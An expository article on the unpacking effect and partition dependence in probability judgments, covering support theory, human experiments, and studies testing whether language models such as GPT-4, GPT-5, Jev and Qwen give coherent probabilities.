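# Unpacking effects and partition dependence in language model probability judgments

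## How describing an event in parts changes its judged probability

The unpacking effect is the tendency to give an event a higher probability when the question names some of the ways it could happen. Partition dependence is the related tendency for an event's judged probability to change with how the possibilities are divided into a list. A judge who follows probability theory would show neither effect. For example, dying of "a natural cause" and dying of "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" are the same event, so they should get the same probability. Psychologists have studied such effects in people since the 1970s, and researchers have tested language models for them since 2024.

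The best-known human figures come from *Support Theory* (1994), in which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people about causes of death in the United States. Participants put the probability of death from cancer at 18%, from heart disease at 22% and from "other natural causes" at 33%, for a total of 73%. Other participants judged the probability of death from a natural cause, with no causes named, to be 58%, which is 15 points lower for the same deaths. Ignorance is a poor explanation, because everyone who answered the short question had surely heard of cancer, but it is less clear whether they had it in mind when they answered.

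### Support theory

In textbook probability a number attaches to an event, however anyone words it. Tversky and Koehler proposed that people's judgments attach to descriptions instead, so that two descriptions of one event can carry two numbers. They called a description a hypothesis, and gave each hypothesis A a *support*, s(A), meaning the strength of the evidence for A as it appears to the person judging. That evidence can be hard data, such as a homicide rate, or no more than a feeling that Jim sounds like an engineering student, to take two examples from Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*. When exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A rather than B is

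P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A has support 3 and B has support 2, A gets 60%. So far this is only bookkeeping, and it would fit a perfectly consistent judge. The inconsistency enters with an inequality. Take A to be "homicide", and split it into A1, "homicide by an acquaintance", and A2, "homicide by a stranger". In the form that Rottenstreich and Tversky gave the theory in 1997,

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

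A phrase that names both kinds of homicide gets at least as much support as the word "homicide" alone. When each kind is assessed separately, the two support values add up to at least the support for that phrase. Koehler and colleagues suggest that naming the parts may increase support by reminding people of a possibility they had overlooked or by drawing attention to one they already had in mind. Both effects would produce the same inequality, so a rise in judged probability alone doesn't show which one caused it.

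The formula and the inequality together explain why separate answers can add up to more than 100%. Suppose there are four hypotheses, exactly one of them true, each with support 1. Someone who compares A with the other three, each named, gives it a probability of 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, and four such answers total 100%. But when the question names only A, the alternative is "not A", whose support may be less than 3. Koehler and colleagues write that support as w × 3, where w lies between 0 and 1, and a lower w means people discount the unnamed hypotheses more. At w = 0.5, each hypothesis gets 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the four answers total 160%.

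Physicians' probability judgments for mutually exclusive outcomes can sum to well over 100%. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician judged only one of four outcomes, knowing that colleagues were judging the others. On average, they gave 14% to death in hospital, 26% to death within a year of leaving hospital, 55% to survival for between one and ten years, and 69% to survival beyond ten years, for a total of 164%.

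One might suspect something simpler, that people inflate whatever a question asks about. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this with 149 medical students in Toronto and the same patient. Half judged the chance that he would survive his stay in hospital, and half the chance that he would die there. If people inflate whatever they are judging, both numbers should be too high. The averages were 78% and 21%, which sum to 99%. Support theory requires a sum of 100% here, because swapping A and B in the formula gives two fractions that add up to one. (The rule does have exceptions. Macchi and colleagues, in 1999, asked some people how probable it is that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and asked others about the reverse. The average answers summed to less than 100%.)

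People may also take the question as a hint, inferring from a question about cancer that cancer is common. To address this, Tversky and Koehler asked each participant to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with exactly that many children. Participants had no reason to treat a digit chosen this way as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still summed to more than 100%.

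How far the total exceeds 100% depends on the evidence as well as on the number of parts. Koehler and colleagues told 115 students and staff at Stanford that a student majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course the student had taken. Participants judged the probability of each major separately, for each of four courses. Only 7 of the 115 gave totals of 100% or less. Totals were higher when the course was typical of social science students (statistics, or Western civilization) than when it was not (French literature, or modern physics). A typical course is evidence for all four majors at once, but under probability theory it cannot raise all four probabilities, because they must add up to 100%.

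To account for this, the paper makes the discount grow with the support of the hypothesis: w = 1 − b × s(A), where b is a positive constant. If b is 0.1 and the four majors have support 1 each, w is 0.9 and the total is about 108%. If each major has support 5 instead, w drops to 0.5 and the total rises to 160%. The idea is that someone who sees a strong case for psychology does not go on to think through the other three majors. The same judge can therefore give very different totals in two experiments with different scenarios, which matters when comparing totals from different language models.

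Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, offer a rival to support theory that does not need discounting. They imagine a person who follows probability theory but has a slightly unreliable memory. The person estimates a probability P by counting remembered cases, and misreads each case with some small probability d. Estimates for uncommon events are then too high on average, because there are more non-cases to misread as cases than cases to misread as non-cases. The average estimate is P + d − 2dP, so when an event has n parts, the estimates for the parts add up to (n − 1)d more than the estimate for the whole. In the causes-of-death study, n is 3 and the gap is 15 points, so an error rate of 7.5% would be enough to produce it. With two complementary events, the errors cancel on average and the estimates sum to 100%, as in Toronto.

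This kind of noise does not explain why a single question gets a higher answer when its wording names the parts. In Costello and Watts's model, every event has the same error rate regardless of how the question is worded. The causes-of-death figures fit both accounts, so they cannot be used to tell which is right. Whether a result can distinguish the two depends largely on exactly what the experimenter asked.

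### Three effects, three experiments

Writers often use "unpacking" for three different findings, and an example helps to distinguish them. A friend is late for dinner, and one kind of explanation is a travel problem: heavy traffic, a missed train, or some other trouble on the way. The numbers that follow are invented.

*Subadditivity* occurs when people judge the parts of an event in separate questions and their answers sum to more than the probability given for the whole. Suppose one person gives a 50% probability of a travel problem. Three other people are each asked about one part, and they answer 25% for heavy traffic, 20% for a missed train and 20% for any other travel problem, which sums to 65%. Each person gave only one answer, so the inconsistency appears only when the answers are added. Tversky and Koehler's 73% and 58% are a result of this type, though people sometimes describe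 the study as if one group had answered a single question that listed the causes.

The *unpacking effect* is a difference between people's answers to two wordings of the same question. Some people are asked "How likely is it that a travel problem held her up?" and say 50%. Others are asked "How likely is it that heavy traffic, a missed train or another travel problem held her up?" and say 58%. Each person gives only one answer, so the difference cannot come from random errors that accumulate when several answers are added. The effect corresponds to the left-hand step of the inequality, from s(A) to s(A1 or A2).

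*Partition dependence* occurs when the probabilities a person assigns to a list, which must sum to 100%, depend on how the list divides the possibilities. Given the list "a travel problem; something else", a person might assign 50% to each. Given "heavy traffic; a missed train; another travel problem; something else", the same person might assign 20% to each of the three travel entries, 60% in all, and 40% to something else. Each set of answers obeys the rules of probability, so the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared. The probability of a travel problem rises by ten points because it is listed as three entries instead of one.

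A judge can show one of these effects without the others. The forgetful person in Costello and Watts's model is subadditive, but wording doesn't change their judgments. Someone who splits probability evenly across every list is as partition dependent as possible, but their probabilities for a list never add up to more than 100%.

More detail can also lower a judged probability. In *The Unlikelihood Effect* (2022), Karmarkar and Kupor told 390 people that everyone has a 58% chance of catching a certain infection from a flea bite, and asked how likely the infection seemed. Some participants also read the names of seven kinds of flea that carry it. Others read the same names with a percentage beside each, such as 8%, adding up to 58%. The percentages made the infection seem less likely, but the names alone did not. Karmarkar and Kupor think that people who see several small numbers come closer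 to averaging them than to adding them. They also cite 2004 work by Sloman and colleagues in which a category seemed less likely when its description named a limited set of examples. A test for the unpacking effect therefore has to allow for a change in either direction and treat the choice of examples as part of the experimental design.

### Equal shares as a starting point

Partition dependence has a separate explanation that does not involve support. The *ignorance prior* is the probability of 1/n that someone with no other information gives each of n listed outcomes. Someone who knows nothing about ten candidates in a competition gives each a 1 in 10 chance of winning. Under this prior, an event's probability depends on how the list divides the outcomes. Someone who knows nothing about the late friend gives a travel problem 1/2 on the two-line list and 3/4 on the four-line one.

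Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, propose that people start from equal shares, even though they usually know something about the events, and then adjust too little. Suppose a person believes that a travel problem is 40% likely but adjusts only halfway toward that figure. The answer moves from 50% to 45% on the two-line list and from 75% to 57.5% on the four-line list. Across five studies, they found the bias with both discrete events and continuous quantities. It was smaller when people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, who draw up such lists professionally, also showed it.

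Redelmeier and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior doctors at Stanford, and told them that she had exactly one condition and that their probabilities should add up to 100%. Half of the doctors got a short list: gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The long list added three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, before "none of the above". Doctors with the short list assigned 50% to "none of the above", while doctors with the long list assigned a total of 69% to the four entries that covered the same possibilities. Doctors with the long list gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% from those with the short list.

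Dividing probability equally among the listed options would give gastroenteritis 33% on the short list and 17% on the long one, almost exactly what the doctors said. Equal division does not fit ectopic pregnancy, which by subtraction received about 19% on the short list and 15% on the long one, so the doctors were clearly also using their medical knowledge. Being reminded of appendicitis would shift the estimates in the same direction. Fox and Clemen argue that reminders cannot fully explain the effect, citing their own studies and older ones in which people failed to notice missing branches in a diagram of possible faults.

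The cleanest human evidence for the role of equal shares comes from questions where people already know all the possible outcomes, so the wording can't remind them of one they had forgotten. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that next Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week, which suggests two outcomes (hotter or not) and a share of 1/2. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven outcomes and a share of 1/7. Across three questions of this type, with 94 participants, 49% of answers to the second wording were 1/n (1/7 in this example), compared with 19% of answers to the first.

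Fox and Rottenstreich also tested whether the "which one" wording makes any event sound less likely. They asked 42 other people how likely it was that the warmest day would fall on a weekday rather than at the weekend. Counting days now gives 5/7, or 71%, which is more than 1/2, so if the "which one" wording leads people to count days, it should produce the higher estimates. It did, with an average of 72%, compared with 61% for the other wording.

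Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of this work with 603 Americans online. Average answers were 32% and 27% for the Sunday question, and 57% and 67% for the weekday question. Both differences were in the expected direction but smaller than in 2003. A question about which of 30 large companies' stocks would rise most showed no reliable difference, nor did a choice between a sure $10 and a $50 bet on one of those stocks. In the original study, 23% took the bet under the two-outcome wording and 11% under the other, compared with 21% and 24% in the replication. The pull toward equal probabilities in people's stated numbers looks real but modest, and its effect on their choices is in doubt.

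### Reading a probability from a language model

A language model works on text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software then picks a token, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. There are three main ways to get a probability for the late friend out of this process. Each of them is a *readout*:

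- *Token probability* is the probability the model assigns to a word, option letter or phrase as the continuation of its prompt. If the prompt lists "A. a travel problem" and "B. something else" and asks for a letter, one looks up the probability of "A" as the next token.
- *Stated probability* is a number the model writes as its answer, such as "55%". Much of the literature calls it a verbalized probability.
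- *Sample frequency* is the share of repeated answers to one prompt that name a given outcome. One asks a hundred times why the friend is late and counts the answers that blame travel.

The three readouts need not agree. The model generates "55%" as it does any other text, and that number may differ from the probability of the letter "A" in the same prompt. A model might split its token probabilities evenly over a list and still write sensible numbers when asked, or do the opposite. A claim that a model shows an unpacking effect is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which readout the experimenter used.

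How an event is described matters in practice because people act on probability judgments, and because the description can change a decision even when nobody asks for a probability. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the same case, a 43-year-old woman with a fever and a headache who was taking steroids for lupus. For half of the students, the case ended with the remark that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". For the other half, the remark also named four more serious conditions. A brain scan is not the normal response to sinusitis, and 20% of the students who read only that diagnosis recommended one, compared with 32% of those who read the longer list.

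When someone asks a language model why a pump keeps failing, or which illness fits a set of symptoms, the list of candidates may come from the user, from a programmer who wrote a form months earlier, or from the model's own earlier output. If a worn seal gets 30% on one list and 15% on another with the same evidence, the choice of list partly determines what the mechanic checks first. The mechanic sees only one list, with probabilities that add up to 100%, and can't tell from it that another list would have given the seal a different probability.

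Redelmeier and colleagues advised clinicians to break up broad categories and to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. An expert can do that, but someone who consults a model because the subject is unfamiliar will often not know which of the listed possibilities are broad.

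## The first tests: GPT-4 and Llama 2 in 2024, GPT-5 in 2026

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked four models for probabilities and checked whether the answers were consistent with one another. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, and the versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The questions covered 24 pairs of events. Twelve pairs described the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". The other twelve were political, economic or technological, such as Britain leaving the European Union by 2025 and Greece leaving it by 2025.

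For each pair, A and B, a model received six separate questions about the probabilities of A, B, "A and B", "A or B", "A and not B", and "B and not A". Its instructions were to reply with only a number between 0 and 1, so the measure was the probability the model stated.

It is hard to say whether 0.3 is the right probability for a cold, rainy day in England. But six answers about the same two kinds of weather can contradict each other, and that is easy to check. Zhu and Griffiths combined the answers into eight sums, Z1 to Z8, each of which must equal zero for any two events if the probabilities are coherent. Costello and Watts had earlier used sums of this kind to test people. One of them is

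Z1 = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Days that are both rainy and cold count twice in the two added terms and twice in the two subtracted ones, so everything cancels. The sum that matters most here is

Z3 = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

Z3 tests subadditivity by adding the probabilities a model gives to two mutually exclusive parts of an event, then subtracting the probability it gives to the whole. Each probability comes from a separate question. For example, "rainy or cold" can be split into "rainy" and "cold but not rainy". If a model gives those parts 0.50 and 0.25 and the whole 0.65 (invented numbers), Z3 is 0.10 and the model is subadditive by ten percentage points. Z7 does the same with three parts: A without B, B without A, and both together.

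In people, Z1 and Z2 average close to zero, Z3 to Z6 are above zero, and Z7 and Z8 are about twice as far above it. Zhu and Griffiths found this pattern in all four language models. The deviation grows with the number of added terms minus the number of subtracted terms, which is zero for Z1 and Z2, one for Z3 to Z6, and two for Z7 and Z8. Every answer seems to be too high by a similar amount, and these errors cancel when a sum subtracts as many answers as it adds. The deviations were smaller in the larger models of both the GPT and Llama series, but no model was fully coherent.

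Someone asked about "a natural cause" might not think of cancer, but the whole in this test, "rainy or cold", already names both kinds of weather. The positive Z3 is therefore unlikely to arise because the model overlooks one of them. Zhu and Griffiths considered two other explanations, both of which psychologists had developed to account for human judgments.

### Misread memories and cautious estimates

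Costello and Watts's account of unreliable memory is usually called *probability theory plus noise*. It predicts that the average estimate of a probability P is P + d − 2dP, or (1 − 2d)P + d, where d is the error rate. The true probabilities cancel in each of the eight sums, and they still cancel when all of them are multiplied by 1 − 2d. This leaves one d for each added term in excess of the subtracted ones, so Z1 averages 0, Z3 averages d, and Z7 averages 2d.

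Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, get the same averages from a person who never misreads anything. Their example is a fairground game in which players throw balls at a coconut on a stick. To judge the chance of a hit, a person remembers or imagines some throws and counts the hits. With a single remembered throw that hit, the raw share of hits is 100%, which is a foolish estimate to draw from one throw. So the person tempers the count with a prior, meaning a belief about likely values that is in place before any cases come to mind. In effect, the person adds b imaginary hits and b imaginary misses. With S hits among N throws, the estimate is

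(S + b) / (N + 2b)

At b = 1, one hit in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3. A larger b means a stronger prior, which pulls the estimate closer to one half. The adjustment makes estimates more accurate on average when N is small and the prior is roughly right, but the estimates for the parts of an event no longer sum to the estimate for the whole. Suppose the one remembered ball also knocked the coconut off its stick. The person then gives 2/3 to "hit and knocked off" and 1/3 to "hit but not knocked off". These sum to 1, but the person gives only 2/3 to "hit" on its own.

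The general case takes only a few lines. If the event's probability in the person's own mental model is p, the N samples contain Np instances of it on average, so the average estimate is

(Np + b) / (N + 2b)

Now divide the event into k parts that exclude each other, and ask about each part separately. The parts' probabilities sum to p, but each estimate brings its own b, so the k estimates sum to

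(Np + kb) / (N + 2b)

Subtracting the estimate for the whole leaves an excess of

(k − 1)b / (N + 2b)

The excess does not depend on p, or on how p is divided among the parts. With N = 10, b = 1 and p = 0.3, the whole gets (3 + 1)/12, or 0.33, and three parts get a total of (3 + 3)/12, or 0.50. The entire 17-point difference arises because the person allows for a small sample once when judging the whole and three times when judging the parts.

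The person in this example overlooked nothing. The ten samples contain the three parts in their proper proportions, and the question about the whole draws on the same kinds of cases as the questions about the parts. Subadditivity can therefore arise without the person being reminded of anything, so a total of 0.50 for the parts against 0.33 for the whole is not by itself evidence that naming the parts brought overlooked possibilities to mind. The 15-point gap in Tversky and Koehler's causes-of-death study would require only b = 1 and about 11 samples per question.

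The excess shrinks as N grows. With 100 samples instead of 10, the estimate for the whole is 0.30 and the estimates for the three parts total 0.32. The excess also shrinks with a weaker prior. Zhu and colleagues estimated b at 0.27 from how often English texts use phrases such as "doubtful" or "fair chance" and the numbers people attach to those phrases. With ten samples, that value would make three parts exceed the whole by about 5 points instead of 17. On this account, the better coherence of larger language models would correspond to more samples or a weaker prior, though no one has observed either inside a language model.

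The two accounts give identical averages for all eight sums whenever d = b/(N + 2b), so those averages can't be used to distinguish a noisy memory from a cautious estimate. To separate the accounts in people, Zhu and colleagues added conditional questions, such as how probable frost is on an icy day. The Bayesian Sampler best fitted the average answers of 40 of the 59 participants, but the evidence was mixed when Zhu and colleagues fitted the individual answers. Zhu and Griffiths did not ask the language models conditional questions, and say their results do not clearly favour either account.

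Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler for theoretical reasons. Under certain assumptions, training a model to predict the next word is equivalent to training it to infer the process that generated the text. A question about rain would then lead the model to infer an underlying probability of rain, and a prior would affect the answer. One assumption is that the order of the observations carries no information. This is clearly false of words in a sentence, and Zhu and Griffiths say it may not hold for tokens. They also assume that the model truthfully reports the probability it has inferred. They offer the link between next-word training and the Bayesian Sampler as a conjecture, and the experiment doesn't test it.

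Like the noise account, the simple Bayesian Sampler does not produce the unpacking effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a more realistic sampler would start its search from whatever example the question names. Common examples would lead it to many more cases and raise the estimate, while rare ones would lead it to cases that are hard to find and lower it. This fits the human results, which go in both directions, but it relies on an added assumption about where the search starts, which is not part of the prior or the misreading.

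The accounts also predict that the estimates for an event and its opposite sum to 1 on average, because those estimates are (Np + b)/(N + 2b) and (N(1 − p) + b)/(N + 2b). Yet *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) reports that a language model's separate answers for A and "not A" typically do not sum to 1. Random scatter would explain this if the totals fall above and below 1 equally often. If they fall mostly on one side, that would count against the accounts.

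### Would answering 0.5 every time look the same?

A model that answered 0.5 to every question would produce the same pattern, even though its answers would carry no information about the weather. Z1 would be 0, Z3 would be 0.5 and Z7 would be 1, so Z7 would again be twice as far from zero as Z3.

Zhu and Griffiths raise this objection themselves. They reply that people rarely give the same answer each time they are asked a question, and that language models' answers vary too. They gave each model each prompt five times at a temperature of 1, the setting at which the software draws tokens according to the model's own probabilities. Answers varied most for events whose average answer was near 0.5 and least for events near 0 or 1, so the variance plotted against the average forms an inverted U, as it does in people. The Bayesian Sampler predicts this shape, with a variance of Np(1 − p)/(N +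 2b)². Costello and Watts's original version predicts the same variance for every event, but it also produces the inverted U with a small change, which is to count a sample of memories instead of all of them.

This reply answers the objection that a model might say exactly 0.5 every time, but it is less effective against a milder version, in which a model's answers partly track the right probability but drift toward the middle because of a preference for unremarkable numbers learned in training. The Bayesian Sampler's average estimate is a weighted average of p and 0.5. With N = 10 and b = 1, five sixths of the weight is on p and one sixth is on 0.5. The learned preference would produce identical averages with no sampling and no prior. The inverted U doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because answers that average 0.02 and can't go below zero have little room to vary. The results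 show that the models' stated numbers lean toward one half, and that larger models lean less, but they don't establish why.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) soon applied the same sums to forecasting. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, they built ten tests from questions on prediction websites and in the news. Their "But" test uses the same three terms as Z3, and their "AndOr" test uses the same four as Z1. They point out that a forecaster who always answers 50% would pass several of the ten, including the one that compares an event with its opposite. That forecaster would fail "But", which requires two of the probabilities to add up to the third, because two answers of 50% add up to 100%.

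A set of answers failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model that works through a problem in text before answering, failed "But" on 60% of the sets from prediction websites and 63% of the sets from the news, and "AndOr" on 65% and 57%, respectively. The surpluses in individual answers cancel in "AndOr", so if they were the only problem, o1-mini should have failed it far less often. Its answers must also have varied a good deal from one question to the next. The score measures the size of an inconsistency but not its direction. A failed "But" test could therefore mean that the parts summed to less than the whole, so the 60% is not a rate of subadditivity.

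### GPT-5 and 553 human judges

A newer model, GPT-5, gave very different results. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) used human answers that Huang and colleagues had collected shortly before the 2020 US presidential election. Each of 553 people gave 78 probabilities, from 0 to 100, that Donald Trump or Joe Biden would win certain states. Some questions were about one state, some about two states joined by "and" or "or", and some about one state given the result in another. One group judged Ohio, Missouri and Michigan, and the other judged Georgia, Montana and Nevada.

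GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions 553 times, for a total of 43,134 answers. In each run, Imannezhad and colleagues prompted it to answer as one of the human participants, described by age, gender, education and home state, and as though the election had not yet happened. They let it see only these instructions and its seven most recent questions and answers, as a rough imitation of human memory.

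Imannezhad and colleagues looked for two errors that psychologists have studied for decades. In a *conjunction fallacy*, "A and B" gets a higher probability than at least one of the two events. This is an error because whenever both events happen, each one happens. In a *disjunction fallacy*, "A or B" gets a lower probability than at least one of the two events. Either error is called double when the combined probability is too high or too low compared with both events. They also checked complementarity, the rule that probabilities covering every possibility must sum to 1. They did this for the two candidates in one state (treating a Biden win as the opposite of a Trump win) and for the four combinations of winners in two states.

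| Measure | Human judges | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "And" questions with a conjunction fallacy | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "Or" questions with a disjunction fallacy | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of conjunction fallacies that were double | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Average distance from a sum of 1, two candidates in one state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average distance from a sum of 1, four combinations in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |

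Someone who ignored the questions and answered 50% for all four combinations would get a total of 2, which is 1 too high. The human participants, at 1.250, did worse than that on average.

On average, GPT-5 put Trump 84 points ahead of Biden in Montana and Biden 39 points ahead of Trump in Michigan, so its good totals did not come from answering 50% throughout. It also put Trump 10 points ahead in Georgia, which Biden won, so it was not simply recalling the result. As a further check, Imannezhad and colleagues ran 100 of the personas on the 2028 election, with "the Democratic candidate" and "the Republican candidate" in place of names. The fallacy rates were even lower, at 12.9% for "and" and 14.7% for "or".

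The visible answers are a bigger complication. The six single-state questions always came first, so all of GPT-5's earlier answers to them were still in view. After giving Trump 70 in Ohio, it could read that number and give Biden 30. The comparison with people is still reasonably fair, because they had the same opportunity and were off by 25 points on average. The comparison with the 2024 models is much less fair, because those models had to reply with a bare number, while GPT-5 ran at its default setting, which allows some reasoning before it answers. Imannezhad and colleagues expect the memory limit to matter little, but they did not try other lengths. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) supports their view. In that study, seven newer models answered every question in a separate conversation, and their probabilities for a full set of alternatives still typically summed to within 0.02 of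 1.

Across GPT-5's runs, the severity of its remaining conjunction fallacies had a correlation of 0.97 with the severity of its disjunction fallacies, compared with 0.03 in people. Imannezhad and colleagues see a resemblance to an early "quantum" model of judgment, which uses mathematics from physics and assumes that thinking about one event changes how a person judges the next. That model allows single fallacies, rules out double ones and makes the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. They add that GPT-5's high correlation may only reflect how rarely it erred.

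Ordinary arithmetic might also produce it. Suppose GPT-5 works out "A or B" by adding the probabilities of A and B and subtracting that of "A and B", as the textbook rule says. If it gives 30% for A, 60% for B and a mistaken 33% for "A and B", the rule gives 57% for "A or B". "A and B" is then three points higher than A, and "A or B" is three points lower than B. Every conjunction fallacy would come with a disjunction fallacy of the same size, so the two rates would be almost equal, as 18.8% and 18.7% are. This is a guess, but it is easy to test, because it means that Z1 is zero for each pair of states, not just on average.

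An error rate of 18.8% may also sound worse than it is, because it counts any excess, even of one percentage point, and most of GPT-5's were small. Other recent models do better on other questions. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models and found that three never violated the conjunction rule and the others did so in at most 10% of cases. How often a model errs depends heavily on how close together the probabilities in a question are. Costello and Watts showed why for people. If A is only slightly more probable than "A and B", a little random variation is enough to reverse the order of the two estimates. Error rates from different sets of questions are therefore a poor measure of progress between models.

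Imannezhad and colleagues did not compare a category with three or more of its parts, as Tversky and Koehler did with causes of death. Their closest test was the sum over four combinations. Both the noise account and the Bayesian Sampler predict that this sum will exceed 100% by 2b/(N + 2b), or 17 points with N = 10 and b = 1, but GPT-5 showed practically no excess. However, four outcomes that cover everything must total 100%, and a model with its earlier answers in context can make the last one fit. "A natural cause" has no such known total, so a model can check its figures for cancer, heart disease and other natural causes only against its own estimate for the whole category, which GPT-5 never had to give.

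The 43,134 answers could still provide evidence about subadditivity with two parts, because they include every term of Z3: Trump winning Ohio, Trump winning Missouri while Biden wins Ohio, and Trump winning Ohio or Missouri. Imannezhad and colleagues report fallacy rates and complementarity but not this sum, so their study does not show whether GPT-5 has the surplus that Zhu and Griffiths found in GPT-4.

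## A direct test of support theory on two 2026 models

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested two newer models for subadditivity and the unpacking effect on the same set of short texts. One model, Jev, gave three mutually exclusive answers probabilities that summed to 1.14 on average. Neither model showed the unpacking effect. When a question named the remaining possibilities, the models gave them a slightly lower probability, not a higher one.

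### Models that answer only in probabilities

Jev is a *decision model*, which answers yes/no or multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. TypeSafe AI, a San Francisco company, released it in September 2026. A program sends Jev a text, such as a customer's email, and one or more questions about it. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes three kinds of question. A yes/no question returns a number between 0 and 1, a choice question returns a probability for every option on a list, and a score question returns a position on a scale. OpenAI now sells a similar service (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026).

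Software can act on these numbers, for example by passing a refund request to a human whenever the probability of fraud is above 0.3. TypeSafe therefore trains Jev to be *calibrated*, using a method that *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. According to *Jev CEO* (AI Engineer, 2026), the goal is for answers with a probability of 80% to be correct about 80% of the time.

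Calibration is a property of large groups of answers, so a model can be nearly calibrated and still give inconsistent probabilities in a single case. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a text supporting a claim and 0.6 to the text not supporting it. A program that acts on any probability above 0.5 would then accept or reject the claim depending on how its programmer phrased the question.

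TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture or training data (Tang and Zheng, 2026, *Typed Decision Models*), so outsiders cannot tell how it produces its probabilities. The comparison model, Qwen3.8-27B, is an ordinary language model that anyone can download, so its token probabilities are easy to read. Li and colleagues measured its probabilities in two ways. For the token probability, they took the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token and rescaled them to sum to one. For the stated probability, they asked the model to write a number for each answer. They turned off its option to reason before answering.

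### Ten questions about each text

Of the 160 items, 100 came from ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence makes the second definitely true ("entailment") or definitely false ("contradiction"), or leaves it open ("neutral"). The other 60 came from PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with passages from the relevant study. Here the labels were "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive", depending on which answer the passages support.

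In one of the sentence pairs, the first sentence explains that routine screening will require emergency staff to feel responsible for dealing with substance abuse. The second reads "Routine screening has no impact on substance abuse prevention." Of 100 people who had labelled this pair, 60 chose contradiction, 37 neutral and 3 entailment. Both models received questions of four kinds about it:

- "Is it true that the label is entailment?"
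- "Is it true that the label is not entailment?"
- "Is it true that the label is either neutral or contradiction?"
- "Which label applies?"

Li and colleagues asked the three yes/no questions about each of the labels "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", and asked the choice question once, for a total of ten questions. Each question began with a paragraph that defined all three labels and stated that exactly one applies. "Not entailment" and "either neutral or contradiction" therefore describe the same event.

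This setup allows several checks that don't require knowing the right label. If the answers are coherent, the probabilities of "is X", "is Y" and "is Z" sum to 1, "is X" and "is not X" sum to 1, and "is not X" has the same probability as "is Y or Z". Support theory predicts that for people, the three separate probabilities will sum to more than 1, "is X" and "is not X" will still sum to about 1, and "is Y or Z" will get a higher probability than "is not X" because it names the alternatives that "is not X" leaves implicit.

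Li and colleagues sent Jev each question in a separate request. They also sent all ten together, and the answers changed no more than when they repeated the same request. Jev evaluates each question in a request without access to its other answers, so unlike GPT-5 in the election study, it could not adjust its last number to fit the earlier ones.

### Totals above and below one

Jev's three "is X" probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's token probabilities summed to 0.71 on average, and to less than 1 on 132 items. Li and colleagues conclude that Jev is subadditive in the way people are and that Qwen is not.

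That conclusion comes from comparing the parts with a whole whose probability is known to be 1. A second test compares the sum of two parts with the probability the model itself gives for the two together. In the example above, the difference is the probability of "neutral" plus the probability of "contradiction", minus the probability of "either neutral or contradiction". Because the labels exclude each other, this is the same calculation as Z3, the sum that Zhu and Griffiths used on GPT-4. On average, the parts exceeded the whole by 0.137 for Jev and 0.041 for Qwen.

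So Qwen is mildly subadditive by this second measure, which compares its separate answers with its answer for the whole, even though its three probabilities add up to well under 1. Both results hold because Qwen's token probabilities for "yes" were too low on every kind of question, and were lowest, relative to the right value, when the question named two labels. For an event such as "a natural cause", only the second measure is available.

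Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev*, report a similar result for three models named JevK5, which are not the version that Li and colleagues tested. They sorted harmful texts into 12 categories and joined these in pairs to make six broader ones. On average, the models gave each broader category a lower probability than the sum of its two parts. This is weaker evidence of incoherence, because a text can belong to both narrow categories, and their probabilities can then coherently sum to more than the probability of the broad one. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by stating in every question that exactly one label applies.

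### Where the extra 0.14 comes from

The three labels' probabilities must sum to 1, so their average must be one third, whatever the right probability of "entailment" is for any single item. Likewise, the three "not X" probabilities must average two thirds, and so must the three "Y or Z" probabilities. Li and colleagues compared each model's actual averages with these values. They added this analysis after seeing the main results and describe it as exploratory.

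| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| Is the label not X? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| Is the label Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |

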